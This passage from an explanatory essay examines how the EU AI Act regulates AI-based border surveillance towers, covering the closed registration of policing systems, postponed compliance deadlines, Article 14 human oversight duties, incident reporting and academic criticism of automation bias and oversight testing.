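High-risk systems must be registered in an EU database that is mostly public. Entries for policing, migration and border control go in a closed section that only the Commission and national supervisors can read. Article 49 does not require these entries to include the description of the system's data and operating logic or the summary of the authority's rights assessment.

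The risk of helping smugglers could justify withholding a tower's range, but it could hardly justify withholding the fact that a police force uses software to detect people, or the name of the company that made it. Greek tender papers have already disclosed more than that. Campaigners in the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition objected that the Act creates a separate, weaker regime for police and migration authorities, and the closed register is their clearest example.

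Supervision is stronger than one would expect from the register. Member states must assign it to their data protection authority or a similarly independent body. In Greece, that could be the authority that fined the migration ministry over Centaur. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises EU agencies such as Frontex. Equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents, though since the 2026 amendments they must request them from the supervisory authority.

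The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because of the word "exclusively", a government should not be able to exempt a border tower merely by calling migration a security threat. If soldiers run a tower but the border police also receive its alerts, the police use should bring it within the Act. The Court of Justice has held in cases on phone data that a government cannot avoid EU law just by invoking national security. Still, an outsider would struggle to challenge a national security claim about a system that appears in no public register.

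### When the duties begin

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days before, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for border and policing uses. The stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

A company that follows the relevant European standards is presumed to comply with the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one relevant standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Tower manufacturers therefore have no finished standard that explains what effective oversight requires.

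The Act will apply to systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly, except that providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The grace period applies to a type and model, so a manufacturer that has sold one unit of a tower before the 2027 date may go on selling identical ones without meeting the new requirements. Greece's new system on its northern borders, due in 2027, and any later copies could therefore run for nearly three years before anyone has to show that operators can oversee them.

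The EU's shared databases have the latest compliance deadline. AI components of systems such as the Entry/Exit System have until 31 December 2030 to comply if they are in service before 2 August 2027, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. ETIAS has no launch date. If it misses the 2027 cutoff, any AI in it would lose the extension and have to comply years earlier than if it had started in time.

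The amendments did not change Article 14, but they relaxed the duty in Article 4. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now only have to take measures that support such understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. Article 26 still requires training for operators who oversee high-risk systems.

### A tower that detects people without identifying them

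The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page gives surveillance towers as an example of high-risk systems when their alerts trigger a border response. This includes towers that only label a shape "person" without identifying anyone, because the high-risk list covers systems that "detect" people as well as those that recognise or identify them. The type of sensor makes no difference. Systems used for both rescue and border control are included, but those used only for rescue are not.

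The software must still qualify as AI. A radar that sounds an alarm when anything moves probably does not, while a program trained on images to tell people from cattle does. It is unclear whether the software in the Evros towers qualifies.

Article 14 mostly governs what happens after an alert, which the operator must be able to interpret, doubt and dismiss. It does not require anyone to justify "person" as the target category, or give the operator a right to change the category or the threshold. Other articles come closer to regulating these choices by requiring the provider to assess risks to fundamental rights, use training data that suit the place and people involved, state how accurate the system is and disclose known circumstances in which it fails. A manufacturer whose software misses people lying down should therefore have to find this out and put it in the instructions. That would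 supply much of what was missing in the imagined case where the engineer and the operator each relied on the other.

These duties concern how well the software recognises its category. The buyer and the manufacturer choose the category, and the authority's rights assessment is the only occasion to question it. A tower that accurately flags everyone who approaches a river to seek asylum could pass every technical requirement. The asylum rules still apply, and the draft guidelines repeat that a high-risk classification does not make a use lawful, but an engineer checking conformity would not be looking for a pushback. The manufacturer also checks the tower's conformity itself, whereas biometric systems can require an outside assessor.

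Article 14 is harder to apply to missed detections. The closest provision requires that human overseers be able to monitor the system and notice malfunctions. Pressing the stop button would only make a missed rescue more likely.

The Act's rules on serious incidents may matter more here than its oversight rules. A provider that learns its system may have directly or indirectly caused a death must report it to the supervisor, normally within ten days. An authority that identifies such an incident must tell the provider. CBP has no comparable duty. But the European duty depends on someone suspecting a link between the body and the tower, and the authority has no explicit duty to look for one. Police may also withhold sensitive operational data from the provider. The logs could help an inquiry months later, but the Greek police will have deleted the thermal images by then.

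### Criticism of Article 14 and its defence

Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, who study AI law, have criticised the Act's treatment of automation bias. It requires providers to enable operators to be aware of the bias, but this is difficult to enforce because a supervisor cannot easily prove that an operator was unaware of it. They also argue that putting the duty on the provider neglects causes that the deploying authority controls, such as workload and the setting in which people use the system. Border control supports this argument, because a manufacturer cannot fix staff shortages in a police force.

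*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Article 14 for not addressing the related problem that people supervise more accurate systems less well. The experiment with simulated aircraft engines supports this concern, although a more accurate tower may still make fewer errors overall.

Ben Green's broader objection, that oversight policies make flawed tools look acceptable, applies only partly to the Act. A provider cannot sell a poor classifier just because a human reviews its output, since accuracy, data quality and record-keeping are separate duties. In that respect the Act is better than the policies Green had most reason to criticise. But it does not go as far as his main proposal, because it does not require authorities to show by experiment that their officers catch the system's errors.

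The defence of Article 14's vagueness is that one text has to cover exam marking, medical devices and border towers, and no fixed review time or number of reviewers would suit them all. Standards and tests can add the detail later. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist would confirm that the control room has an override button and that operators attended a course, while an experiment would count how many planted errors the operators caught.

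The experiment is worth its cost for border towers because the same few tower models are used at hundreds of sites, so one good test would be useful to many control rooms. The standards bodies could still include it in their unfinished oversight standard. If they settle for a checklist, manufacturers who meet it will be presumed to comply.
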